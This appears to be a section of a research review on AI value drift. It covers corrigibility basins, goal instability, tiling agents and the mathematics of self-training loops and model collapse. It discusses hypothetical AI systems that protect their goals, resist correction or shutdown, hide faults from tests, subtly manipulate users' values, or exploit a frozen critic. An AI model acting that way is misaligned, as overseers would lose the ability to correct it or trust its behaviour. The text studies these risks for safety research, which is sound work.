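### Rewarded agents and unrewarded rewriting

Agents that learned from successful tasks often became less safe, while models that rewrote their principles without an outside reward mostly kept their stated values. The reward may explain the difference. For example, when refunds earn high ratings, an agent's memory fills up with successful refunds, and each one makes it more likely to give another. A model that rewrites its principles without a reward may keep expressing the preferences it learned in training. This explanation fits Roe and colleagues' finding that traits mostly persist or fade when nothing selects for them.

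But the experiments differ in too many other ways to show that reward is the cause. The memory studies measured what agents did, while the rewriting studies mostly measured what models wrote. The coding agent that stopped refusing harmful requests might still have listed honesty and safety among its values if asked. The instructions also differed, since a request for guiding principles invites a model to state its values and a request for useful coding strategies does not. Das and colleagues searched for failures, but nobody looked for situations in which the self-written prompts would lead to harm.

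A cleaner experiment would give two copies of the same agent the same tasks and let both edit their notes and principles. Only one copy would see ratings of its work. Researchers would then score each copy's edited notes and principles, as well as its behavior on the same held-out tests. If reward is the cause of the drift, the rated copy should behave worse even if both copies still list the same values.

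## Whether goals survive learning and reflection

The models that rewrote their own principles mostly kept the values they stated, but their runs were short and they learned little about the world. An agent that works for years will acquire new concepts and may rethink what it is trying to do. Steven Byrnes argues that its goals will then drift by default, even if it tries to keep them. Paul Christiano is more hopeful about agents that are nearly corrigible, meaning disposed to accept and assist correction by the people responsible for them. He argues that such agents will tend to become more corrigible over time. Both arguments rest on reasoning and thought experiments, with almost no experimental evidence.

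### Why learning might change a goal

Byrnes named the problem "goal instability under learning and reflection" in *On unfixably unsafe AGI architectures* (2020). His argument, which he developed further in later discussions, has four premises:

1. An agent's goals refer to concepts that it has learned.
2. Learning changes those concepts.
3. The agent cannot know how a thought will affect its goals until it has had the thought.
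4. Once its goals have changed, it judges the change by its new goals, so it has no wish to go back.

The first premise follows from the design Byrnes has in mind, in which a learned value function scores the contents of a learned world model. Someone who likes football likes a concept in their own world model, and they can't plan for something they have never conceived of. An agent that aims to do what its overseer wants has to rely on its own concept of what people want, which will change as the agent learns about people.

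Byrnes illustrates the argument with a story about an AI system that tries to do whatever its supervisor wants. It reads a psychology textbook and realises how much she loves her best friend. Because it tends to adopt her attitudes, it starts to care about the friend too. Then it wonders what it would do if she tried to hurt the friend. It finds the idea horrifying and resolves to obey her in everything except that, so it now has a goal that it won't let her correct.

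Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that the system's real mistake is a false belief that the supervisor's feelings will never change, and that false beliefs can undermine any goal. Byrnes replied that the system need not believe anything false. In his account, its goals have shifted slightly because an old instinct has combined with a new understanding of people. He admits that the story is made up and anthropomorphic, so it shows how drift could happen but not how likely it is.

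The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. People who change their minds about one thing usually keep most of their other goals. If one of an agent's goals changes but it keeps its wish to be corrected, it may report the change and let someone reverse it. Changes are dangerous when they also damage that wish, as in the story.

### Four ways for values to go wrong

*My AGI Threat Model* describes several specific problems, including ambiguous reward, where the same rewards fit more than one goal. An agent that loses reward whenever someone catches it lying might learn to dislike lying, or only to dislike getting caught. It will behave the same way in either case until it has a chance to lie undetected.

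An agent also has to guess what caused a reward, and it may credit the wrong thing. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett once felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love, but she was coming down with the flu. An agent that makes this kind of mistake will learn to value something its designers never meant to reward.

Desires can conflict, too. Byrnes likes candy but also wants to be healthy. When he isn't hungry, he can act on his wish for health by throwing out all the candy and making it harder to buy more. Similarly, designers might try to give an agent a balance of motives, but the agent might act on one motive to suppress the others, and it may be hard to predict which one.

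The last problem is an ontological crisis, in which a new view of the world makes it uncertain what an agent's goal refers to. Suppose an agent's goal is to do what its programmer wants, and it thinks of the programmer as a single rational being. It later learns that people want contradictory things depending on the situation. The goal's wording is the same, but it's no longer clear what would satisfy it.

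Not all of these problems count as drift. An agent that only ever disliked getting caught had the wrong goal from the start, so this is goal misgeneralisation, even if nobody notices for years. In an ontological crisis, a goal that worked well stops working because of something the agent learned. Byrnes imagines an agent that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, decides that everything is conscious, and stops valuing human lives above those of ants. Tests during those seven years might not have revealed the problem.

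Herd and colleagues describe one possible protection, which Richard Loosemore proposed. If an agent attaches value to very many concepts, redefining any one of them should have little effect on its overall motives. This would help if the agent redefined a single concept such as "pet", but perhaps less if a new theory of consciousness changed many concepts at once.

### Agents that protect their goals

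One reply to Byrnes is that a capable agent would try to prevent such changes. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their own goals unless designers counteract this tendency.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. In a few cases a system might accept a change to its goals, but it would still judge the change by its current goals. A system that had run out of money might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might agree to changes that preserve some of its goals if the alternative was destruction.

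Alex Turner, also an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in reply to Byrnes. Most people would refuse a pill that made them slightly more willing to murder, even for a large reward. They would be especially wary if they expected to be offered more pills later, because each one would make the next easier to accept. Turner thinks this reasoning holds for a wide range of agents that can reason well about themselves.

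Byrnes answers that most changes in goals come without warning. Someone might read a newspaper article about a patient in a coma, start thinking about consciousness, perhaps three months later, and end up slightly less opposed to murder. They had no reason to avoid the article, and by the time they reach the conclusion, they no longer see it as a mistake. Byrnes agrees that almost any agent with goals will try to keep them, but he doubts that trying is enough.

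How an agent makes decisions also affects how well it protects its goals. Herd and colleagues imagine offering someone an implant that causes permanent ecstasy without harming their health. Someone who wanted the most total future pleasure would accept, but someone who judged the implant by their current goals would refuse, because it would make them stop caring about those goals.

But judging everything this way takes a lot of computation, because the agent must predict each option's consequences in detail. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent evaluates its actions fully but uses a quicker method to choose what to think about. This could stop it from deliberately rewriting its goals, but it would protect less against the drift Byrnes describes, which begins with an ordinary thought.

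### What the work on tiling agents proved

Some researchers have looked for mathematical guarantees that an agent's goals will persist. An agent that can build improved versions of itself, which then do the same, is called a tiling agent because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. According to *Tiling agents*, a short reference page on the forum LessWrong, the original agent needs some way to trust that its successors will keep similar goals.

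Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Marcello Herreshoff presented early results in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). They used formal proof because small risks add up. If each self-modification had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, 1,000 modifications would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one. A proof carries no such risk at each step if its axioms are true.

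Löb's theorem, a result in logic related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, is an obstacle to this approach. It implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove, in general, that everything it proves is true. So an agent that demands proof before building a successor cannot fully trust one that will act on proofs in the same system. It could trust a successor with a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this "Löbian obstacle", but they had only a crude extension to agents that reason with probabilities and no good solution for agents with limited computing power.

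A commenter doubted that the work would ever be relevant, because there might be billions of equally plausible designs for advanced AI. Yudkowsky replied that researchers have to start somewhere. He compared the work to describing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a description is very far from a working chess program, he said, but someone who can't give even that is confused about the problem.

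*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) avoids the Löbian obstacle by studying agents that reason with probabilities. In the paper's definition, an agent trusts its later self if it would not modify that self given the chance. The paper studies updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever it would have committed to before it knew which situation it would face.

Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy, π, at once. Let eff(π) be a policy that looks the same from the outside but involves no self-modification. The theorem assumes that the world rewards only outward behaviour, so that the expected utility, E[u], is the same for both:

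E[u | π] = E[u | eff(π)]

Every self-modifying policy has an equally good alternative that involves no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to change itself. But this agent settles every future decision in advance, so it never has to trust a later self to think independently.

A more realistic agent decides as each situation arises, which can give it reasons to change itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red the other time, it will choose red this time too, so it would do better as an agent that could coordinate its two choices. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind won't want to modify itself either, but only under strong assumptions. One is that each modification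 changes a single response. Another is that the agent can estimate how good its future choice will be as accurately as if it already knew the choice, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

They expect some limits on self-modification to remain even in more realistic theorems about learning agents, because an agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change to itself and so can't learn from experience whether the change was good.

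These results do little to answer Byrnes's argument. They show when an agent has no incentive to change itself, which he mostly grants, and they treat the agent's utility, u, as fixed. In his argument, the meaning of the goal changes without the agent ever deciding to change it.

### Christiano's basin of attraction

Christiano set out the opposing argument in *Corrigibility* (2017). Most agents would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so an agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences will pass the distortion on, and later generations may add more. A corrigible agent would instead prefer successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it knows the overseer would want it to understand them better, so it helps correct its remaining errors.

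If this is right, corrigible agents lie in a basin of attraction, a set of starting points from which a process returns to the same end state. Designers would only need to get human values close enough at first for the agent to want correction. Christiano compares the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, because small missteps do little harm.

Christiano also has an answer to Omohundro. His agents act on the overseer's short-term preferences, and an overseer usually prefers an agent that does not protect its goals from change. Such an agent turns off when someone presses the off button because that is what the overseer wants. Christiano thinks that people's dislike of being lied to or ignored is easy to predict, and that smarter agents will predict it better. He has less confidence in an agent that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's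 long-term values. If its values differed even slightly from the overseer's, it would have a reason to resist.

The argument applies directly to training loops. Christiano expects an agent's values to drift somewhat as it becomes more capable, but he thinks the agent will keep correcting the drift unless the drift is large enough to destroy its corrigibility. He acknowledges that some small changes to a mind would destroy corrigibility, and says designers have to make such changes unlikely. He also doesn't regard learned corrigibility as sufficient protection against failures in situations unlike the agent's training, because the corrigibility itself may fail there.

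Max Harms has since proposed making corrigibility an agent's only goal. According to an interview with Harms, other goals, even good ones such as improving the world, give an agent reasons to resist being shut down.

### A basin can be stable without being broad

The word "basin" covers two claims. One is that a fully corrigible agent will stay corrigible because it notices and repairs any damage to its corrigibility. The other is that a partly corrigible agent will become fully corrigible. Both could be true, but a fully corrigible agent might also stay that way while most partly corrigible agents settle into some other state.

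Some flaws in an AI system's obedience are easy to repair. If the system obeys only polite requests, its owner can politely ask it to obey all requests. Byrnes gives a harder case, a system that always does what its supervisor wants unless this would cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. It would follow well over 99.9% of instructions, but it would resist any attempt to remove the exception, because removing it might endanger the frogs.

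The share of instructions that an agent obeys is a poor measure of how corrigible it is. It matters more whether the agent will accept an instruction to change the part of it that is wrong. A commenter compared this to a space probe that engineers can reach only by radio. The engineers can recover from uploading an awkward programming language, but not from an upload that stops the probe from receiving signals. Shah thinks an agent with a 95% correct definition of corrigibility would help people reach a fully correct one. Byrnes accepts that this is true for some meaning of "95% correct", and thinks it would be very useful to find out which.

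### A million directions of change

Byrnes also doubts that corrigibility is stable at all. For it to be stable in a neural network with a million parameters, the network would have to recover from a change in any of a million directions, and from combinations of them. One change might distort its understanding of what people want, and another might impair its ability to monitor itself.

If the million directions were independent, a 99.9999% chance of recovery in each would give only about a 37% chance of recovery in all of them. But if recovery depends entirely on one common cause that works 90% of the time, the chance is 90% however many directions there are.

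Shah's reply depends on this difference. The same argument would show that an AI system is unlikely to stay risky, or even intelligent, since these properties would also have to survive changes in a million directions. A single argument can cover many cases, just as one proof shows that 1 + 1 does not equal 3, 4 or any other number except 2. Counting directions is especially misleading when an intelligent agent chooses its own changes. For example, most ways of handling a glass would break it, but the glasses in Shah's house are mostly intact. Turner added that learning is likely to change a system in relatively few of the possible directions.

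Byrnes answered that intelligence survives training because training measures performance and corrects any decline. Nobody knows how to measure corrigibility this way, because a deceptive agent can take the same actions as a corrigible one and get the same score. The agent would have to keep its corrigibility stable by monitoring itself.

Shah is right that the number of directions in which an agent's values could drift proves little by itself. But if the agent relies on self-monitoring to prevent drift in every direction, damage to the monitoring removes all of that protection at once. Byrnes points out that a single change might weaken the monitoring, the agent's desire to be corrigible, its idea of what corrigibility means, or all three.

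### Whether human values have a basin

A perfectly corrigible agent still only follows its overseer, who may be wrong. Wei Dai raised this problem in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). People may give too much weight to a current ideology or choose advisers who flatter them. They may also misjudge new risks, such as messages that an AI has optimised to persuade them. A person and a corrigible AI therefore act on a distorted version of what the person would want after better reflection. The pair will end up with good values only if human values have a broad basin of attraction of their own.

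If human values do have a wide basin of attraction, an AI that tried to learn them directly could also start with errors and improve, so corrigibility would lose some of its advantage. One commenter thought that a corrigible AI was at least less likely to make today's mistakes permanent. Dai was not convinced, because an overseer who dislikes hearing opposing arguments could do the same. Another commenter suggested that the basin may be wide in some directions and narrow in others, so people would have to be careful about how they reflect. Dai doubts that humanity will be careful enough, given how few people study the question.

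Dai and Christiano had discussed a related problem in the comments on *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), an essay by Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong imagined an old billionaire who asks his valet for help choosing a charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good. Almost anything the valet says will shape the billionaire's values as well as his choice.

Christiano proposed testing for manipulation by asking the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it admits that it wants to change the user's beliefs, the user can tell it to stop. If it lies, it will have to invent more and more to keep its story consistent, which is a much clearer failure. Dai replied with a case that would pass this test, in which an AI sincerely believes that the user should adopt some value and honestly sets out the arguments. But its understanding of moral philosophy is slightly biased,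 and its explanations are extremely persuasive. Even after asking many questions, the user notices nothing wrong and adopts a mistaken value.

Christiano agreed that the AI must be corrigible to the user as they are now, not as they were at the start, because otherwise there would be no basin. Dai pointed out that the AI can then move the basin by changing the user, and that small errors could build up. The same thing happens in a training loop when the policy influences the critic that judges it. Christiano accepts the problem but considers it less urgent than making AI corrigible. He suggested that changes in work, schooling and religion over the last few centuries may have altered people's values more than AI will, and in ways they never endorsed. This comparison makes the danger seem less exceptional, but those changes took centuries, and AI might change people's values much faster.

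### Faults that testing does not reveal

Jeremy Gillen makes a more practical objection in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (December 2025). He argues that in practice the basin describes ordinary engineering, in which people test a system, find a fault, fix it and test again. Corrigibility makes this safer because the system doesn't interfere, but people can repair only the faults they find.

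Gillen compares this to building a new kind of cargo ship with only a lake to test it on. The builders can soon fix leaks, drag and poor handling. But the customer needs a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, conditions that no test on the lake can reproduce. The builders have to work out how the ocean differs from the lake and strengthen the ship accordingly. If they only fix what goes wrong on the lake, the ship may sink in its first serious storm.

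Early tests may not show whether an AI system's goals will last after it has completed several large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Suppose a system behaves well because it imagines what an overseer would say, but consults this imagined overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. It will pass every early test, but as it learns more, it will consult the overseer less, and eventually not at all. Training can also hide a fault instead of removing it. If developers train a system not to show some worrying behaviour, they may not know whether they have fixed the cause or only taught the system to pass the test.

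A corrigible AI could help to look for such faults, but Gillen thinks it would mostly be guessing about its future self, just as the researchers are. One reader asked why it couldn't report problems as it began to run into them. Gillen accepted that this could sometimes work but expected many changes to be too quick, because people usually realise all at once that they no longer endorse a habit. The reader pointed out that people often take years to change a habit after that, and that people who lose their religion often do so in stages, as their doubts grow. Gillen agreed that the comparison was fair and likened the developers to a pastor who sometimes notices the doubts in time.

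Seth Herd largely agreed with Gillen. Herd had been more optimistic but now thinks there isn't much of a basin, although AI systems of roughly human ability might still give useful help before they discover that their goals differ from ours.

Roger Dearnaley disagreed, arguing that an AI has good reason to ask questions, study people and accept corrections if it knows that it is working for someone else and does not fully understand their interests. As it becomes more capable, it can do more of this work itself, so progress can continue beyond what humans can test. He added that engineers can test an AI under easier conditions first, just as they can test a ship on short trips in calm seas before sending it into a storm.

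Gillen replied that such an AI is corrigible only while it remains uncertain. Once it is confident that it understands human values, it will stop deferring to people, even if a flaw in its design has led it to the wrong conclusion. Dearnaley answered that a good reasoner never becomes completely certain. If people's reactions would be a one-in-a-billion coincidence if its current view were right, it should look for a new explanation. This helps with mistaken beliefs about what people want, but less so if the AI understands what they want and has stopped caring.

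Gillen concludes that this approach is almost guaranteed to fail, which goes further than the argument supports. In the ship example, tests on a lake can't establish that a ship is safe at sea, but a ship that passes them may still be strong enough. Another commenter similarly argued that a long list of events that could reveal a hidden fault is not evidence that the fault exists. Gillen answers that training leaves so much about a system's motives undetermined that some faults are very likely. He bases this estimate on imagining many possible designs and how each could go wrong, and he acknowledges that looking for problems this way could make him overestimate the risk.

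### Whether a critic can detect damage to itself

The disagreement is partly about timing. Shah regards keeping one's goals stable as a skill that improves with intelligence. A toddler surrounded by buttons that scramble its brain will soon press one, but an adult who knows what the buttons do will avoid them. Byrnes replies that what matters is whether an AI learns this skill before it becomes dangerous. Making the AI more capable may not help, because a more intelligent mind is also harder to understand, even for itself.

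The deeper disagreement is about the critic, the part of an agent that judges the agent's changes. Christiano's argument works if the critic stays reliable while the rest of the agent learns. Byrnes doubts that it will, because the critic also learns. If learning distorts an agent's idea of correction, the agent will use the distorted idea to check itself and may find nothing wrong.

In *Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes explored one way to protect the critic. The agent judges a plan by what its overseer would think of it now, not by how pleased the overseer will be later. A plan to brainwash the overseer would earn approval afterwards, but the present overseer would reject it. Byrnes thinks human pride works in a similar way. People who admire an honest friend usually won't trick the friend into thinking that they are honest too, because they can imagine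 the friend's disapproval while planning the trick.

No person could check the billions of plans an agent might consider, so the agent needs a learned stand-in for the overseer. The stand-in would reject a plan to corrupt it, but it could still change through ordinary learning, which involves no plan to reject. Byrnes leaves open what happens if the stand-in stops matching the real overseer. A commenter noted that nothing inside the agent would then correct it.

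Another option is a critic that doesn't learn. Byrnes has suggested keeping an old copy of an agent, running it occasionally to show it what the current version is doing, and letting it reverse any harmful changes. Later learning could not damage this copy, but the copy might not understand what it was judging. If the newer agent proposed an experiment based on physics discovered since the copy was made, the copy would have to trust the newer agent's explanation or reject the plan without understanding it.

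Experiments could help settle parts of this debate, but according to the interview with Harms, essentially nobody has tested his proposal, either by training a model or by building a benchmark. In one useful experiment, researchers would deliberately give a model a flaw like the frog exception, then check whether the model mentions the flaw when asked about its goals and whether it helps them remove it.

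## When a loop settles and when it runs away

Some training loops have a basin of attraction, a range of starting points from which models settle into the same state. Christiano hopes corrigible agents have a similar basin. In other loops, a small difference between models grows with every round. For simple loops, we can prove mathematically which will happen by checking whether one round moves two similar models closer together or further apart.

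### Fixed points and contraction

Suppose a model accepts a share m of gambles, and one round of training changes that share to:

m′ = 0.5m + 0.2

A model at 0.40 stays there each round, so 0.40 is a fixed point. A model that starts at 0.80 moves to 0.60, 0.50 and then 0.45, while one that starts at 0 moves to 0.20, 0.30 and then 0.35. The gap between the two models halves each round, from 0.80 to 0.10 after three rounds.

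A rule F that shrinks gaps in this way is a contraction. Formally, there is a number q below 1 such that, for any two starting points a and b:

|F(a) − F(b)| ≤ q|a − b|

A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and after t rounds the distance to it is at most qᵗ times the original distance. The same holds for many traits at once, given a suitable measure of distance between two models.

A loop can have a fixed point and still be unstable. The rule m′ = 1.2m − 0.08 also leaves 0.40 unchanged, but it widens every gap by 20% each round. After 20 rounds, a model that started at 0.41 has reached 0.78, and one that started at 0.39 has fallen to 0.02. Real loops are rarely linear, so a loop may shrink gaps in one region and widen them in another. It can then have several fixed points, and each one attracts nearby models if the rule's slope there is between −1 and 1.

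### How an anchor changes the selection formula

Without an anchor, the selection formula took a model from 0.30 to 0.87 in four rounds, although the judge had only a weak preference for risk. Now suppose that 30% of each round's training data is a fixed set of human answers, which accept 30% of gambles. The other 70% is what the judge kept. With the same agreement of 0.3 and the largest possible spread, the rule becomes:

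m′ = 0.7 × [m + 0.3√(m(1 − m))] + 0.3 × 0.30

At a fixed point m′ equals m, which simplifies to:

m − 0.30 = 0.7√(m(1 − m))

The solution is m ≈ 0.637. The slope there is about 0.64, so each round removes just over a third of any small disturbance. Models that start far apart end up in the same place (figures rounded):

| Round | Cautious start | Bold start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
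| 1 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.01 |

The anchor limits the drift but doesn't reverse it. The trait settles at more than twice its original level, where the downward effect of the human data balances the upward effect of the judge. If the judge no longer favored the trait, the human data would gradually bring the model back to 0.30.

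A larger anchor lowers the level at which the trait settles, from 0.94 with 10% human data to 0.45 with 50%. Keeping it below 0.35 would take about 74% human data, which leaves little room for the model to learn from the loop.

Real runs would be less tidy than this worked example. With half the maximum spread, the trait would settle at about 0.47. The settling point also moves if the judge's agreement changes, as it did during the runs in *value dynamics*. If agreement rose from 0.3 to 0.5 with the same anchor, the trait would settle at 0.78 instead of 0.64.

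### Why training only on one's own output leads to collapse

A loop can also run away when no judge is involved. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) attributes this mainly to finite sampling, which always leaves something out. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of a model's outputs, and the next model trains on 100 of them. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 contains the phrase. If none does, a model that copies its training data perfectly will never write the phrase, and neither will any of its successors.

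If every generation learns only from a finite sample of the previous one's outputs, and copies that sample perfectly, only one output eventually remains. Mathematicians call this state absorbing, because the process can enter it but not leave. Real models also add errors, because they can't represent the data exactly and training doesn't find the best fit.

Shumailov and colleagues also study a model that estimates only a mean and a variance. Each generation fits a normal distribution to a fixed number of samples from the last one. They prove that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, even though each estimate of it is correct on average. This happens because the errors multiply. If one estimate is 50% too high and the next is 50% too low, the variance ends at 75% of its original value (1.5 × 0.5). The mean also wanders because nothing corrects it, and the expected squared distance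 from the original distribution grows without limit.

Larger samples slow the process but don't stop it. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) shows that the expected width of the distribution shrinks by at least a fixed percentage each round, and that this percentage approaches zero as the samples get larger.

Shumailov and colleagues saw milder damage when they fine-tuned successive generations of a small language model, OPT-125m, each on text generated by the one before. When they kept 10% of the original data, the model degraded only slightly. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences, so some of the narrowing may have come from that method rather than from sampling error.

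### Keeping old data and adding real data

These results assume that each batch of generated data replaces the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if developers keep everything. They analysed linear regression, in which a model learns d weights from T examples per round, and each round's labels contain random noise with variance σ². The inputs are independent, with equal variance, and T is at least d + 2. The error on real data after n rounds is then:

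- with replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n
- with accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. By round n, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its noise shifts the weights by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much squared error.

Suppose d = 10, T = 111 and σ² = 1, so the first model's error is 0.10:

| Training data in round n | Error after 100 rounds |
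|---|---|
| Newest batch only | 10.0 |
| Newest batch only, but n times as large | 0.52 |
| All batches so far | 0.16 |

The middle row shows that the benefit doesn't come only from more data. Without the old batches, the error still grows forever, though slowly. *Context Collapse* (2026) finds the same contrast when each round uses new inputs. The error almost surely grows without limit when new data replaces the old.

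Experimental results are mostly consistent with this. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models on simple children's stories, and test loss rose over the generations when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to the earlier data. For a model that generates faces, accumulating data only slowed the damage. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared.

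Accumulation alone keeps the error bounded but never brings it to zero, because the loop receives no new information about the real world. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, add fresh real data and assume that nobody can tell it apart from the generated data. They again fit a normal distribution, to all the data so far. Let sₜ be the synthetic share of the batch added in round t, nₜ the size of that batch, and Nₜ₊₁ the total amount of data afterwards. The fitted distribution converges to the true one if, and only if, this sum is infinite:

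Σₜ (1 − sₜ) × nₜ/Nₜ₊₁

Each term is the new real data as a share of the whole dataset. Any fixed share of real data in the batches is enough, even 1%. If the batches are equal in size, the real share can fall towards zero in proportion to 1/ln t, but 1/√t is too fast.

Accumulating enough data can take a very long time, however. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error of the estimated mean falls in proportion to 1/N, as it would with purely real data. If the synthetic share, s, is more than half, the squared error falls only in proportion to 1/N^(2(1 − s)). Halving the squared error then takes 32 times as much data at 90% synthetic and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99%.

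The early rounds can also be misleading. In one of Turgeman and Tirer's examples, with 90% synthetic data, the error rises by 25% before it starts to fall. A team that watched only those rounds would wrongly conclude that the loop was running away.

Fresh data also helps less when developers discard the old data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image-generation methods that train each round on fresh data and samples from the current model. With 10% fresh data, errors kept accumulating and the outputs moved further from the target.

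### Real data as a contraction

Bertrand and colleagues treat a whole round of retraining as a rule that turns one set of weights into the next, and ask when that rule is a contraction. Every round reuses the real data and adds r synthetic examples for each real one. With unlimited samples, the loop returns to the best achievable model if it starts close enough to it and:

r(1 + Lε/h) < 1/2

Here ε is the distance between the best achievable model's outputs and the real data, h measures how sharply the fit to real data worsens as the weights move away from their best values, and L limits how much that sharpness varies between examples. The bracketed term is at least 1, so the proof covers only loops with at most one-third synthetic data.

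Ferbach and colleagues later removed that limit for models that can represent the data well enough. If the model can match the data exactly, each round multiplies its distance from the best model by the synthetic share of the data. A loop with 70% synthetic data therefore keeps 70% of any error each round. This matches the gambling example without a judge, where the slope is 0.7.

Over a few rounds, it is hard to tell an anchor that will stop drift from one that only slows it. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, retrained eight language models for five generations on a shared pool of their own text. Filling a quarter or half of the pool with human text slowed the change in the models' style, but the style still changed in the same way. The anchored gambling model also starts out like a slower version of the unanchored one, and the difference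 becomes clear only when the anchored one levels off.

### When a judge filters the output

Once a judge selects the synthetic data, real data no longer keeps the loop at its starting point. Even a model that matches the real data perfectly will change, because the judge removes some of its outputs. Ferbach and colleagues show that the average of the weights that determine people's choices still ends up higher than at the start, but that a large enough share of real data limits the change.

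When a person picks one of K outputs, selection can make any given output at most K times as common. Suppose K is 4 and 20% of each round's data is selected, while the rest comes from the original distribution. An image type that began at 5% gets 4 percentage points from the original data (80% of 5) and at most 0.8 times its current share from the selected data (0.2 × 4). Its share therefore rises to at most 8% after one round and 10.4% after two, and never exceeds 20%.

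In general, if selected data makes up a share s of the training set and sK is below 1, no output can become more than (1 − s)/(1 − sK) times as common as it was at the start. This limit is more useful for rare outputs than for common ones. With the same settings, it would allow a trait that starts at 30% to rise to 100%.

Ferbach and colleagues tested this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model produced 50,000 images and the researchers kept 2,500, favouring those that a classifier could label confidently, whatever the label. Yet some classes became much more common than others, presumably because the classifier was more confident about them. When two-thirds of the training data was real, the classes stayed roughly balanced, though the classifier's confidence still rose before levelling off.

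### When the reward is the model's own confidence

The loop in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, which rewards a model for answers it already finds likely, uses no real data. The paper's main quantity is κ (kappa), which measures how unsure the model is of its own favourite answers:

κₜ = average over prompts of 1/πₜ(y\*)

Here y\* is the model's most likely answer to a prompt in round t. If y\* has a probability of 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.01 on the rest, κ is (2 + 100)/2, or 51. Long answers can make κ very large. If every token in a 100-token y\* has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 37,600.

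A high κ makes a single round unreliable, because the model may have to write tens of thousands of answers before it produces its favourite even once. The paper counts a prompt as a failure if the favourite still has a probability of at most one half after training. In the hardest cases, with n training examples, the failure rate after one round is at least on the order of:

√(κ₀ log|Π| / n)

|Π| is the number of models that training could choose between. Failure matters because language models write one token at a time. Suppose 60% of a model's answers begin with "Yes", split evenly among three continuations, and 40% begin with "No" and continue in only one way. Always choosing the likeliest next token gives "Yes" and then an answer with a probability of 20%, although the "No" answer has 40%.

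Repeated rounds make the favourites more likely, so later rounds have more useful examples to learn from. The paper proves that κ moves towards a stable level, U:

κ_T ≤ U + qᵀ(κ₀ − U), with q below 1

If U were 2 and q were 0.5, a κ that started at 1,000 would be below 3 after ten rounds. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the starting value, κ₀.

The benefit of repetition is less clear than this suggests, because repetition improves the final error bound by a factor of two at most. The bound is proportional to the sum of 1/√c and a term that starts at √κ₀ and fades, where c is the lowest probability that any favourite has in any round. Because c also covers the starting model, κ₀ can't be greater than 1/c, so the fading term is never larger than 1/√c. A stronger result would need to measure c only after the first few rounds.

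The theorem also does not account for a biased judge. It assumes that training can reach the ideal model for each round, that favourites never become too unlikely, and that each favourite has a clear lead over its nearest rival. None of these assumptions concerns whether the favourite is true, and success means only that the model has become confident in its own answer.

Suppose a model gives a false answer a 60% probability and the right answer 40%. At one setting, each round of this training squares the odds between them, so the false answer rises to 69%, 84% and then 96%. The model is improving by the theorem's standard. If two other models began at 49% and 51% for the false answer, the first would move towards the truth and the second away from it. κ would fall for both while their answers grew further apart, so the loop reduces each model's uncertainty without bringing the models into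 agreement.

### When the policy and critic both move

A loop can be unstable even if the policy would settle with a frozen critic. Suppose a policy accepts 30% of gambles and the critic gives its highest score to a 40% acceptance rate. If the critic is frozen, the policy moves to 40% and stops. But if each retraining sets the critic's target ten points above the policy's current rate, the target moves to 50%, then 60%, and the policy keeps following it.

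*AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, copies the policy into the critic only every T steps. If a model is its own critic and updates continuously, the same reasoning may get a good score at one step and a bad one at the next. With T = 1, the critic changes at every step, while a very large T leaves the original critic in place.

Freezing the critic also causes problems. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), the policy learned to exploit a frozen critic within a few hundred updates, however good the critic was at first. Retraining the critic on the policy's latest attempts kept its estimates realistic. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) similarly found that a frozen critic's written feedback became less useful as the policy improved.

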